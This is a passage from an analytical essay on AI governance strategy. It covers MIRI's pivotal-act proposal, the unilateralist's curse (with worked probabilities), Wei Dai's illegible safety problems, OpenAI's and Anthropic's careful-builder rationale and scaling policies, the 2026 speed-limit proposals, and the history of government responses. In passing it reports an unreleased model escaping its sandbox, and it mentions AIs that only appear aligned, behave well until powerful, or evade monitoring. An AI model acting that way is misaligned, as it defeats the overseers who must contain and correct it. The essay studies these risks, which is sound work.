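MIRI's Rob Bensinger thought that the wider community had avoided the problem altogether by being vague. He argued in 2022 that most people who discussed AI risk would have accepted the premises of the usual argument, but that for years hardly anyone asked how one of the first groups to build AGI could quickly prevent its spread. He blamed this partly on people who treated alignment as an enjoyable puzzle and so never had to work out what anyone would do with an aligned AI. He also blamed people who wanted to be serious and respectable, and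 who therefore avoided a topic that sounded strange and frightening and talked about governments in comfortably abstract terms. One reader admitted keeping quiet for fear of giving the wrong people ideas, and assuming that cleverer people were working on the question in private.

Others replied that many researchers had not been avoiding the issue. They expected AI to improve gradually, with a series of smaller disasters along the way, so no single group would get the chance to perform a decisive act. One critic pointed out that engineers make nuclear power plants safe with many layers of protection and seldom with heroic interventions. Bensinger's complaint still applies to anyone who cannot explain how such layers would together end the acute risk period. But he is asking for a complete plan, which may involve many participants. Critch's pivotal outcome partly meets this demand because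 it specifies an end state.

Vagueness was also a problem for the people who wanted a single team to act. Another commenter asked what the team would do after melting the GPUs. Every government would regard it as an enemy and start rebuilding the factories. To prevent that, the team would need to be able to defeat the world's armies or take over the governments, and an AI that could safely do either does not seem much easier to build than a fully aligned one. Wei Dai similarly objected that the race would start again the next day. MIRI had always meant melting the GPUs as an illustration, but any real act would also have to keep new chips or projects from appearing for years, which is closer to governing than to a single technical task.

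### One mistaken team is enough

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, suggested as a compromise that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that a good person who happens to end up with an AI capable of one should take the opportunity. He reasoned that by then the person would know that AGI had arrived early and that existing regulation had not been enough to prevent it. He agreed that acting with a possibly misaligned AI would be very dangerous, but he thought ordinary cost-benefit analysis could deal with this. He asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased in that analysis.

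Teams that can act alone may take harmful actions too often even if none of them is biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several agents who can each take an action that affects everyone. Each wants only the common good and acts only if it estimates that the action would do more good than harm, but the estimates contain random errors. A harmful action will happen as soon as one agent makes a large enough error in its favor, however many others judge correctly, so the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. The three philosophers named this the unilateralist's curse after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is the one most likely to have overestimated the item's value.

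Suppose that five teams are each considering a pivotal act that would in fact be a catastrophe, and that each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, the same as for five developers who each have a 10% chance of building an uncontrollable AI. For *N* teams that each have a chance *p* of error, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a 10% chance of error, it reaches 65% for ten teams and 88% for twenty.

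In the model, worse acts are easier to recognize. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 10% chance of error corresponds to an act whose true value lies about 1.3 standard deviations below zero. For a slightly less harmful act, at one standard deviation below zero, each team's chance of error rises to 16%, and the chance that at least one of the five goes ahead rises to 58%. It is somewhat reassuring for ordinary decisions that worse acts are easier to recognize, but less so for a pivotal act, because an AI that only appears to be aligned could make the worst possible act look like a good one.

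The calculation assumes that the teams err independently. Real AI developers surely do not, since they use similar methods and read the same papers. The table shows what happens if the teams sometimes share one judgment, right or wrong, while each team's own chance of error stays at 10%.

| How the five judgments relate | At least one team goes ahead | A majority approves the act |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.9% |
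| Identical half the time, otherwise independent | 25% | 5% |
| Always identical | 10% | 10% |

Shared judgment weakens the curse, because there are fewer separate chances to make a mistake. It also weakens the remedy that Bostrom and his colleagues propose, which is for agents in this position to hold a majority vote and respect the result. A vote cuts the risk of a mistaken action from 41% to under 1% when the errors are independent, but it does nothing when all the teams think alike. Agreement among teams that think alike is also poor evidence of safety. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) includes a simulation of fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all fourteen are wrong about once in twenty million cases. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, this happens about once in seventy.

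Another weakness of a vote among developers is that it leans toward going ahead, because people who think an action is a bad idea tend not to acquire the means to do it. Someone who considers AGI too dangerous to build, for example, is unlikely to be running a company that builds it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) noted in an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* that if the developers share an optimistic bias, even a single developer may be likely to act.

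The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If a good treaty needs ratification by five states, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 41% of the time. A pivotal process that needs everyone's agreement therefore prevents any one party from acting alone, but it also lets any one party block a good agreement.

The curse also supplies part of the case for a pivotal act. One developer can run an unsafe AGI against the wishes of all the others, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. Proponents want one careful team to act because that would stop later developers from launching unsafe systems. A pivotal act is worthwhile if the first team is much less likely to misjudge its own system than some later developer is to launch a deadly one. But teams that go ahead are selected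 partly for confidence, so the 10% figure for an average team is too low for the one that acts.

Historical examples seem to support acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who made colleagues wash their hands, and argues that a general rule of conformity would further slow progress. Bostrom and his colleagues concede that it is far from clear that their principle of conformity would have done good in the past. They suggest that older societies were so hostile to dissent that the unilateralist's curse may have moved them closer to the right amount of it.

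In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that societies often limit the damage from individual misjudgments. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite hints of side effects, because years of trials will catch it if it is dangerous. The curse matters most where such protections are missing, as with very rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong thought future AI would be all three.

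### Problems that a small team cannot see

In 2004, Wei Dai began arguing against MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* gives his five reasons why the plan was bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. The team would have had to rely on its own untested answers about what morality is. It might have missed safety problems that were hard to see. Success would have given a few people the power to remake or destroy the world. Most people would not have trusted the team with the attempt if they had known about it. And the plan predictably drew others into the race while making it hard for people who wanted a pause to attract attention or money.

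Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and officials can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or sits in a common blind spot. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he argues that leaders are unlikely to release a system while they can see an unsolved problem, but may well release one whose problems they cannot see. He thinks work on the most legible problems can therefore do harm, because solving them removes leaders' reasons to delay release. The problems he lists in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* include the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the danger of relying on AI for safety research before it can reason well about philosophy.

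In Dai's view, a small team could not have found all such problems and explained them clearly in time, so it could never have been justified in launching. The plan was pointless if the team was cautious enough to realize this, because it would never have launched, and reckless if the team would have launched anyway.

He compares the task with cryptography. Experts publish a method along with a proof that it is secure, and the whole field has good reason to look for flaws. Yet some methods have turned out to be insecure years later because the proof assumed something false, such as a limit on what an attacker could do. A team working on AGI in secret and in a hurry would have far less help with a much harder problem.

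MIRI's standard of closure, which limits information to those who need it, keeps the number of reviewers small, and this can make hidden flaws harder to find. In an invented example where each reviewer has an independent 5% chance of spotting a flaw, twenty reviewers will find it 64% of the time and a hundred will find it more than 99% of the time. But a large public field could also miss the flaw if all its reviewers had the same blind spot.

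One defender of the plan answered that Dai's argument would prove too much. Many people have been wrongly sure of their home-made codes, but careful experts can still build systems that are probably quite secure and state the conditions under which they are secure. This is a fair point, but cryptographers can usually replace a method after somebody breaks it. MIRI held that alignment has to work on the first dangerous attempt, in which case an undiscovered false assumption would be fatal.

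### What the public would have said

Dai's point about trust is separate from his point about error, because a team might be correct about its AI and still have no right to use it on everyone. He refers to the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories hold that nobody should build superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable.

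The plan's defender, who had signed the statement, said the team should probably go ahead if it had a real, thoroughly checked solution and "a sane and moral process to work out governance". Dai asked what that process was and whether anybody had written it down. He doubted it could coexist with speed and secrecy. The defender replied that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone was going to build it anyway, it might be right to build a safe one first.

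Bostrom and his colleagues considered who should have a vote in such cases. If two out of three capable agents favor an action that would affect millions of others, and almost all of those others oppose it, a vote among only the three seems wrong. But sometimes nobody can ask the public without revealing the secret. Scientists who know how to make HIV spread through the air cannot describe the method to find out whether people want it published. For such cases, the 2013 version suggests that the experts imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew. A team planning a pivotal act could try this, but it would not be an independent check, because the team's belief that the public would approve depends on its belief that the AI is safe.

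Solving alignment would also leave open who should hold power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts misaligned AI as one of several independent catastrophic risks, including the misuse of systems that do exactly what their operators want.

### Compared with what?

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defended MIRI's position because nobody else had. He described his reply as about three quarters his honest opinion and one quarter devil's advocacy.

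Byrnes rejected the claim about the race. Dai's evidence was that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had come across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and later met the investor Peter Thiel through Yudkowsky. Byrnes said this came from Yudkowsky's talking about AI, which he could have done without planning to build any. He doubted that DeepMind's founders had hurried because they expected MIRI to succeed, and guessed that they saw it as a safety group with no relevant technology.

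Byrnes thought that the other four faults were real and that almost any project to build superintelligence would share them. He imagined a large international project modeled on CERN, the multinational European physics laboratory. It would still have to settle open philosophical questions, and it would still overlook the illegible problems. Some of its staff would end up able to seize enormous power, and most of the world would not want what it was doing. If it paused until the world agreed, somebody else would build the system. Byrnes said that MIRI's plan had always been a very bad plan that its supporters thought better than the others, so a list of its faults cannot refute it without a comparison to an alternative.

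He was right about the comparison, but a fault that two projects share can be much worse in one of them. An international laboratory with thousands of scientists would overlook some problems, and a dozen people working in secret would probably overlook more. The laboratory's director might abuse his power, but member governments would be watching him. Byrnes gave such a laboratory some credit for fairer procedure, but still expected a worse result from it than from the MIRI of 2010. He did not explain why having good people at MIRI would outweigh the extra scrutiny.

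Dai preferred instead that nobody build superintelligence for a long time, while people worked on raising human intelligence, which Byrnes doubted would help. Byrnes saw that the dispute depended on whether such a long delay was feasible. He believed that superintelligence needs good ideas more than it needs large amounts of computing power, so regulators would have little to count or confiscate. He also understood Yudkowsky to think that a delay of perhaps a decade or two was the most anyone could hope for. If superintelligence needs huge data centers, a ban is much easier to enforce, and the four faults that Byrnes called unavoidable become reasons for a ban.

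### If governments are as bad as Yudkowsky expects

Some of the objections to pivotal acts fail if governments cannot act. Critch's charge of fallacy would fail because the premise he says is missing would be true. His pivotal process would also be impossible, since it needs several states to work together. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest deferring to existing laws and customs, but they admit that many international matters have no relevant law, and that if everyone follows national law, the most permissive nation decides for the rest. Dai's complaint that MIRI drew attention away from a pause matters little if no pause was ever possible.

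Other objections to pivotal acts get stronger when institutions are inadequate. Critch's argument about intentions still applies, because rivals who learn that someone may attack their hardware have more to fear when no government can protect them. The unilateralist's curse is worst when nothing restrains the one team that has made a mistake. A group that has gained too much power is also harder to remove if courts and legislatures are weak. Illegible problems are harder to catch, because a careful team trained in the universities that Yudkowsky distrusted would probably share those universities' blind spots.

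Whether incompetent institutions weaken the case for seeking public consent depends on why consent matters. If its purpose is to improve decisions, it is only as useful as the institutions that collect and weigh the public's answers. If people have a right not to have strangers gamble with their lives, they keep that right even when their government is incompetent. Overriding it to prevent extinction might still be justified, but only for someone very sure that extinction would otherwise happen and that the act would prevent it. Dai argues that a small team working in secret cannot be that sure, because there may be problems it has not seen.

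## OpenAI and Anthropic as the careful builder

OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable AI systems. Their founders shared MIRI's doubt that anyone would stop careless developers. Each company set out to be among the leaders, build more carefully than the rest, and use that position to make the whole industry safer. Neither has proposed to shut its rivals down by force.

The reasoning goes back to OpenAI's founding correspondence. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. (The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.) Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

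1. Somebody will build very advanced AI, whatever any one company decides.
2. How dangerous it is depends on choices that its builders make.
3. A company at the front can influence those choices in ways that outsiders cannot.
4. A company that starts out careful will stay careful under commercial pressure.
5. Its presence does more to make AI safe than to hurry everyone else along.

The first premise sounds like a claim about technology, but it depends on a low estimate of civilizational adequacy for one task, enforcing a ban. *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote when they led OpenAI, gives mostly economic reasons for the premise, namely that the benefits are enormous, the cost of building falls every year, and more and more developers are joining in. These reasons explain only why many people will want to build superintelligence, and governments ban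 plenty of things that are cheap to make and that many people want. The conclusion "so we have to get it right" also requires the paper's further judgment that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still accepts the premise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks it is undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The worry about authoritarian states is again a belief about institutions, since it assumes that no agreement would hold those states back. The hope of benefits doesn't depend on such a belief, since someone who holds it would want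 to build AI even in a very well-governed world. A company that wants to build AI anyway also has a motive to be pessimistic about governments.

Even if the first premise is true, adding a careful company does not automatically make the world safer. In the earlier example, five hypothetical developers each have a 10% chance of building a system that nobody can control, for a combined chance of 41%. If a careful company with a 5% chance replaces one of them, the combined chance falls to 38%. If it joins them as a sixth, the combined chance rises to 44%, and its example has to lower each rival's chance to about 9% to bring the total back to 41%. If its arrival instead makes the rivals hurry, so that each has an 11% chance, the total reaches 47%. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on its last three premises.

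### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also worried that the last stage of building AGI might become a race that left no time for safety. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

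The promise follows from the argument, because if the world needs a careful builder, that builder doesn't have to be OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once said "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", a remark that Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes in its criticism of the company.

The promise was always weak, though, because OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help. People who start a company because they distrust the existing developers are unlikely to judge them generously. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and the two companies have competed since.

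In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI still cited the clause, along with a cap on investors' returns, as one of the things that kept its incentives in line with a good outcome. Altman then published new principles in *Our principles* (2026), and Euronews (2026) reported that they no longer included the promise to step aside. He had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring.

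This is a respectable reason to drop the clause, since helping a front-runner would concentrate power in its hands. Wide sharing reduces the danger that one group will dominate everyone, but it also makes more capable systems available to the careless developers OpenAI meant to get ahead of.

### Anthropic's policy, from pausing to reporting

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company exists. Its founders thought that AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions had, perhaps within a decade, and they were not confident that it would go well. They held that serious safety research requires the most advanced models, so someone who cares about safety has to have them. They also acknowledged that alignment might be too hard for anyone to solve. In that case, Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence of this and warn the world's institutions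 so that they could prevent dangerous AI. The plan therefore depends on governments in the worst case, when the company's own methods have failed.

Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, found the document unpersuasive in his page of notes on it, *Anthropic*. He pointed out that it hardly discusses incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to go faster. It also doesn't explain why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

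Six months later Anthropic produced a partial answer, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards to match the danger of the models at that level. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research center GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment, regardless of what anyone else did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

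The early revisions kept it but loosened some of the detail around it. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. It also admitted that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, lapses it judged to pose minimal risk (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to design the tests for each level before its models reached the level below. Two months later it stopped requiring its third level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic also tightened parts of the policy, for instance by adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

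The large change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and help the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

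The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless from what it will do only under certain conditions. Two of the conditional commitments involve "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's help with research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Condition | What Anthropic undertakes |
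|---|---|
| None | Keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are; publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months; set public safety goals and grade itself on them; let staff report breaches anonymously |
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon | Delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
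| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that its own risks are contained | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The whole industry acts, ideally under outside regulators | Security that well-funded attackers could not reliably defeat, internal controls that bind even the chief executive, and a strong argument that the models lack dangerous goals |

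The last row contains recommendations for the industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", though it hopes to meet some of them.

No row covers the situation in which careless rivals are close behind, even though the argument for founding a careful company assumes that situation. Anthropic made no commitment to delay then, but it wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, must both approve the reasoning.

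Anthropic's reason is arithmetically sound. In the invented example, a careful sixth developer that drops out lowers the combined chance of disaster only from 44% to 41%, and gives up whatever influence it had over the other five. But a promise to pause also affects what others are willing to promise. If every developer adopted Anthropic's present policy, none would have to go first, because each could wait for strong evidence that the others were being careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which row of the table applies. It concludes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to oversee every relevant developer and judge their safety arguments, so it ends its company policy by asking for a governance strategy.

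The definition of "highly capable" matters too, because neither commitment to delay applies below that threshold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross the threshold on pace if AI tools are speeding up research dramatically but a slowdown in other sources of progress keeps the overall pace constant. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and it admits this has been difficult to define. The clarification fits that purpose, but it also means that AI could be doing a very large share of the research before either commitment applied.

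### Two proposals for a speed limit

By the autumn of 2026, both companies were saying publicly that they could not be careful enough alone. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. Altman told staff that rival labs might coordinate a voluntary pause, though *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that an agreement might be hard to reach.

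On November 30, OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals within hours of each other. In his essay, Amodei proposes legislation. He worries most about what he calls full recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI designs the next AI with no people involved. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), he wants the law to impose a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days and extendable by regulators, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models. Meanwhile, Anthropic would try its own 14-day wait and delay its latest training run by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's CNN report, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

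In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman set out OpenAI's proposal that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future, and think every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

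They suggest perplexity as the measure, as Pachocki had the week before. A language model first trains by predicting the next piece of text. If it gave probability *p* to the piece that came next, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*. Its pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large amount of text, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower perplexity means a better model.

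Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised Pachocki for sharing data that labs usually keep private, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains these drawbacks with his figures.

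Loss reflects only the first stage of training. Much recent progress has come from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models practice tasks such as coding and get feedback on the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 respectively on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though o3 is more capable.

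A company could also easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. A limit on the first stage alone would push companies to focus more on the second, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

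Choosing a measure is easier than setting and enforcing a limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Commenters quoted by InfoQ suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted rules to protect them from Google, open models and Chinese rivals. The suspicion may be unfair, but a company that proposes its own limits can't dispel it without outside checks.

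The exchange is evidence both for and against relying on one careful company. Such a company can hold back for a while. Altman and Brockman wrote that stopping some training and testing in September had come "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic accepted a delay with rivals close behind. But Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants the law to require. The gap is a rough measure of how much more caution he thinks is possible when every company has to wait.

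The proposals also change the first premise. Altman believed in 2015 that nobody could stop AI. By 2026 he was asking every lab to accept limits and to prefer no superintelligence to an uncontrolled one, which makes little sense unless he thinks such an agreement is possible. Amodei still thinks governments cannot stop AI but can slow it down, so he has to explain why they could do one and not the other. To enforce his waiting period, inspectors would need to know when each model finished training and what its developer was using it for internally. A ban on very large training runs would require less inside knowledge of each company, though it would need to cover more countries.

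### Does a careful company speed up the race?

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) argues that Anthropic races toward superintelligence to lead on safety, and that this pushes others to race too. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks the benefit doesn't justify the harm because even Anthropic's standard of safety is far below what the problem requires. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, condemned Anthropic in November for racing toward AI that can build itself.

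The companies' history gives the objection some support. OpenAI's founders started it partly so that Google would not be first, and people who left OpenAI started Anthropic. Each group judged the existing developers inadequate and then became one more competitor. The claim that someone will build it anyway is therefore partly about other people who have accepted the same argument.

Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he thinks it is worth it because a leader has more influence to raise other companies' standards. He calls this mechanism a Race to the Top, and insists that it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice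 after a few such conversations. He also thinks that publishing safety methods lets rivals adopt them, and that publishing risk analyses improves public oversight.

The best evidence for the reply comes from legislation. GovAI's analysts write that company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. If so, one company's voluntary policy helped produce rules that bind its competitors. A research group without its own models would have found that harder.

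There are reasons to discount this. Amodei's evidence about recruits is his own impression, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to seem like a good fit for Anthropic. Nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without the company. Undemanding practices also spread more easily than demanding ones. The 2023 promise to pause was the most demanding example Anthropic had set, and the company withdrew it in 2026 because it could not count on others to pause too.

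Influence over law can also work against safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that a leaked bill Anthropic had drafted was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so many state laws. He strongly agreed with Amodei's November essay that a federal law should be primarily a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz still considers Anthropic the best of the available companies, but insufficient.

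Commercial pressure is also growing. By late October 2026 Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public. Public shareholders would make it harder to abandon an unsafe design, which Carl Shulman had hoped a small team could do. Anthropic's trust and its status as a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh its mission against profit, may help it resist this pressure.

The reply about influence is also hard to reconcile with the argument's starting premise that nobody will stop the other developers. Anthropic deserves much credit for the laws it helped to shape only if governments can make rules that developers obey, and anyone who believes they can has less reason to accept that premise. Amodei takes a position in between. He expects governments to succeed at a slowdown but fail at a ban, and he offers much less evidence for that forecast than for the dangers that make him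 want the slowdown.

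## The argument that governments would respond in time, and the record since

Amodei's forecast that governments can manage a slowdown but not a ban is the latest position in an old disagreement. In 2013 MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser asked whether the world's elite decision-makers could handle the arrival of human-level AI without the special efforts that Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought necessary. He gave a case for hope that they could, and credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman. He didn't endorse the case himself, and he warned that Shulman might not endorse the details.

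### The case for hope in 2013

The argument runs:

1. AI will probably give visible signals before it reaches human level.
2. If it does, elites will probably take safety measures.
3. If they take safety measures, those measures will be enough.

Muehlhauser expected signals because new ideas in AI often need years of small improvements, and because performance in vision, speech and games had mostly risen smoothly. He thought elites might act on them because governments had dealt well with asteroid risk and spent heavily on climate change, and because an AI catastrophe would kill the elites too. He thought their measures might be enough because leaders could find good experts with rules as simple as looking for Nobel prizes, early AI systems could help with safety research, and countries might overcome an arms race.

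He was "not very comforted" by any of this. He said elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and gave the 2008 financial crisis and the Iraq War as examples. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals above 10%, and he expected any measures elites took to be insufficient.

Moderate doubts about each step add up. If the chance of signals is 90%, the most that Muehlhauser's figure allows, and elites then act 70% of the time and their measures suffice 50% of the time, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 32%. The 70% and 50% are invented.

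Muehlhauser (2013), in *Elites and AI*, also collected the opinions on this question that he and two interns happened to find. His own answer was "probably not". Paul Christiano gave the most detailed optimistic answer. He expected it to become fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that AI able to compete with people at most work was coming. Researchers would then move to more relevant problems, and governments would start to worry. Christiano also expected problems of control to arrive roughly in order of difficulty, so that people facing a hard one would already have solved slightly easier ones, where failure did slightly less harm. He thought that as long as control remained poor, the incentive to improve it would be about as strong as the incentive to make systems more capable.

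The argument about incentives barely depends on governments. It assumes that the people paying for a system can see its faults, so it would fail if a system behaved well until it was powerful.

Wei Dai expected "a last-minute scramble by mainstream elites" to slow AI down, probably too late to matter. The economist James Miller thought the American and Chinese militaries might race even if both understood the danger, because each would fear the other winning. Anna Salamon, then a MIRI researcher, noted that everybody has a reason to cooperate because nobody profits if AI kills everyone, whereas somebody would have profited from a German atomic bomb. She and Miller could both be right, since rivals who all prefer a slow race may still run a fast one if none can check what the others are doing.

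### COVID-19 as a rehearsal

A warning shot is a visible AI accident, short of catastrophe, that might move governments to act. Many people who doubt that governments will act on forecasts still hope that an accident would prompt them to. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, argued that the COVID-19 pandemic had already tested whether governments respond to disasters in this way.

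In early 2021 Soares had urged people in effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risk. He called this a practice run for AI. His test case, like Wentworth's in the dispute with Critch, was gain-of-function research on viruses. A pandemic had just cost trillions of dollars and, by his count, killed tens of millions of people. Governments paid for much of the research, and the only people pushing for it were a few scientists who found it interesting. He reasoned that if governments could not restrict this research, they would not restrict AI, which has an enormous industry behind it and poses a much more abstract danger. He judged that the effort had achieved "approximately nothing".

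He had some sympathy for the reply that reformers were young in 2021 and would have more senior friends in government by the time it mattered, but he wanted to know why reasonable people would have so much more influence in 2041.

Commenters disputed both his facts and his inference. One, who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic, concluded that influence was easy to get and that few people were trying. Another reported that Congress had dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a spending bill, which the commenter blamed on a lack of grassroots support. A third pointed out that activists outside effective altruism normally allow six to ten years for a significant reform.

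The best reply was that governments can be competent at one task and incompetent at an easier one. This weakens the inference from viruses to AI, though the person who made the reply had only about a 10% hope of a sane response to AI. One critic listed cases of strong government action, including the response to the September 11 attacks, the repair of computers before the year 2000, and the Nunn-Lugar program, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. This critic thought that governments act when harm arrives suddenly, when it threatens the decision-makers personally, and when somebody has a workable response ready. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than anything on the list, so relying on governments means expecting one of them to do better than any government ever has.

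COVID-19 showed how uneven a government's competence can be. The United States ranked first in the leading index of pandemic preparedness in 2019, then lost more than a million people. But its government also paid companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, and it authorized the first one eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

The history of the gain-of-function rules doesn't fit Soares's summary very well either. A series of accidents in federal laboratories, small as warning shots go, led the US government to stop funding some of this research in October 2014. It resumed funding in December 2017 under a new review process. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, President Trump suspended federal money for the most dangerous work until officials wrote a stricter policy. The government was slow and inconsistent,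 but it did act. A three-year pause may be tolerable for laboratory research, but if Yudkowsky is right, the danger from AI would return as soon as a pause ended.

### A case that went well

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Twenty-eight months later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which every country has since ratified, and the ozone layer is now recovering.

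All three steps of Muehlhauser's argument held, but the last one took a while. The 1987 treaty only required rich countries to halve their use of the main gases over about a decade, which was too little. Three years later governments agreed to end production altogether. So an insufficient measure can still lead to a sufficient one if the danger grows slowly enough to allow a second attempt. Getting from Molina and Rowland's warning to a full phase-out in rich countries took 22 years.

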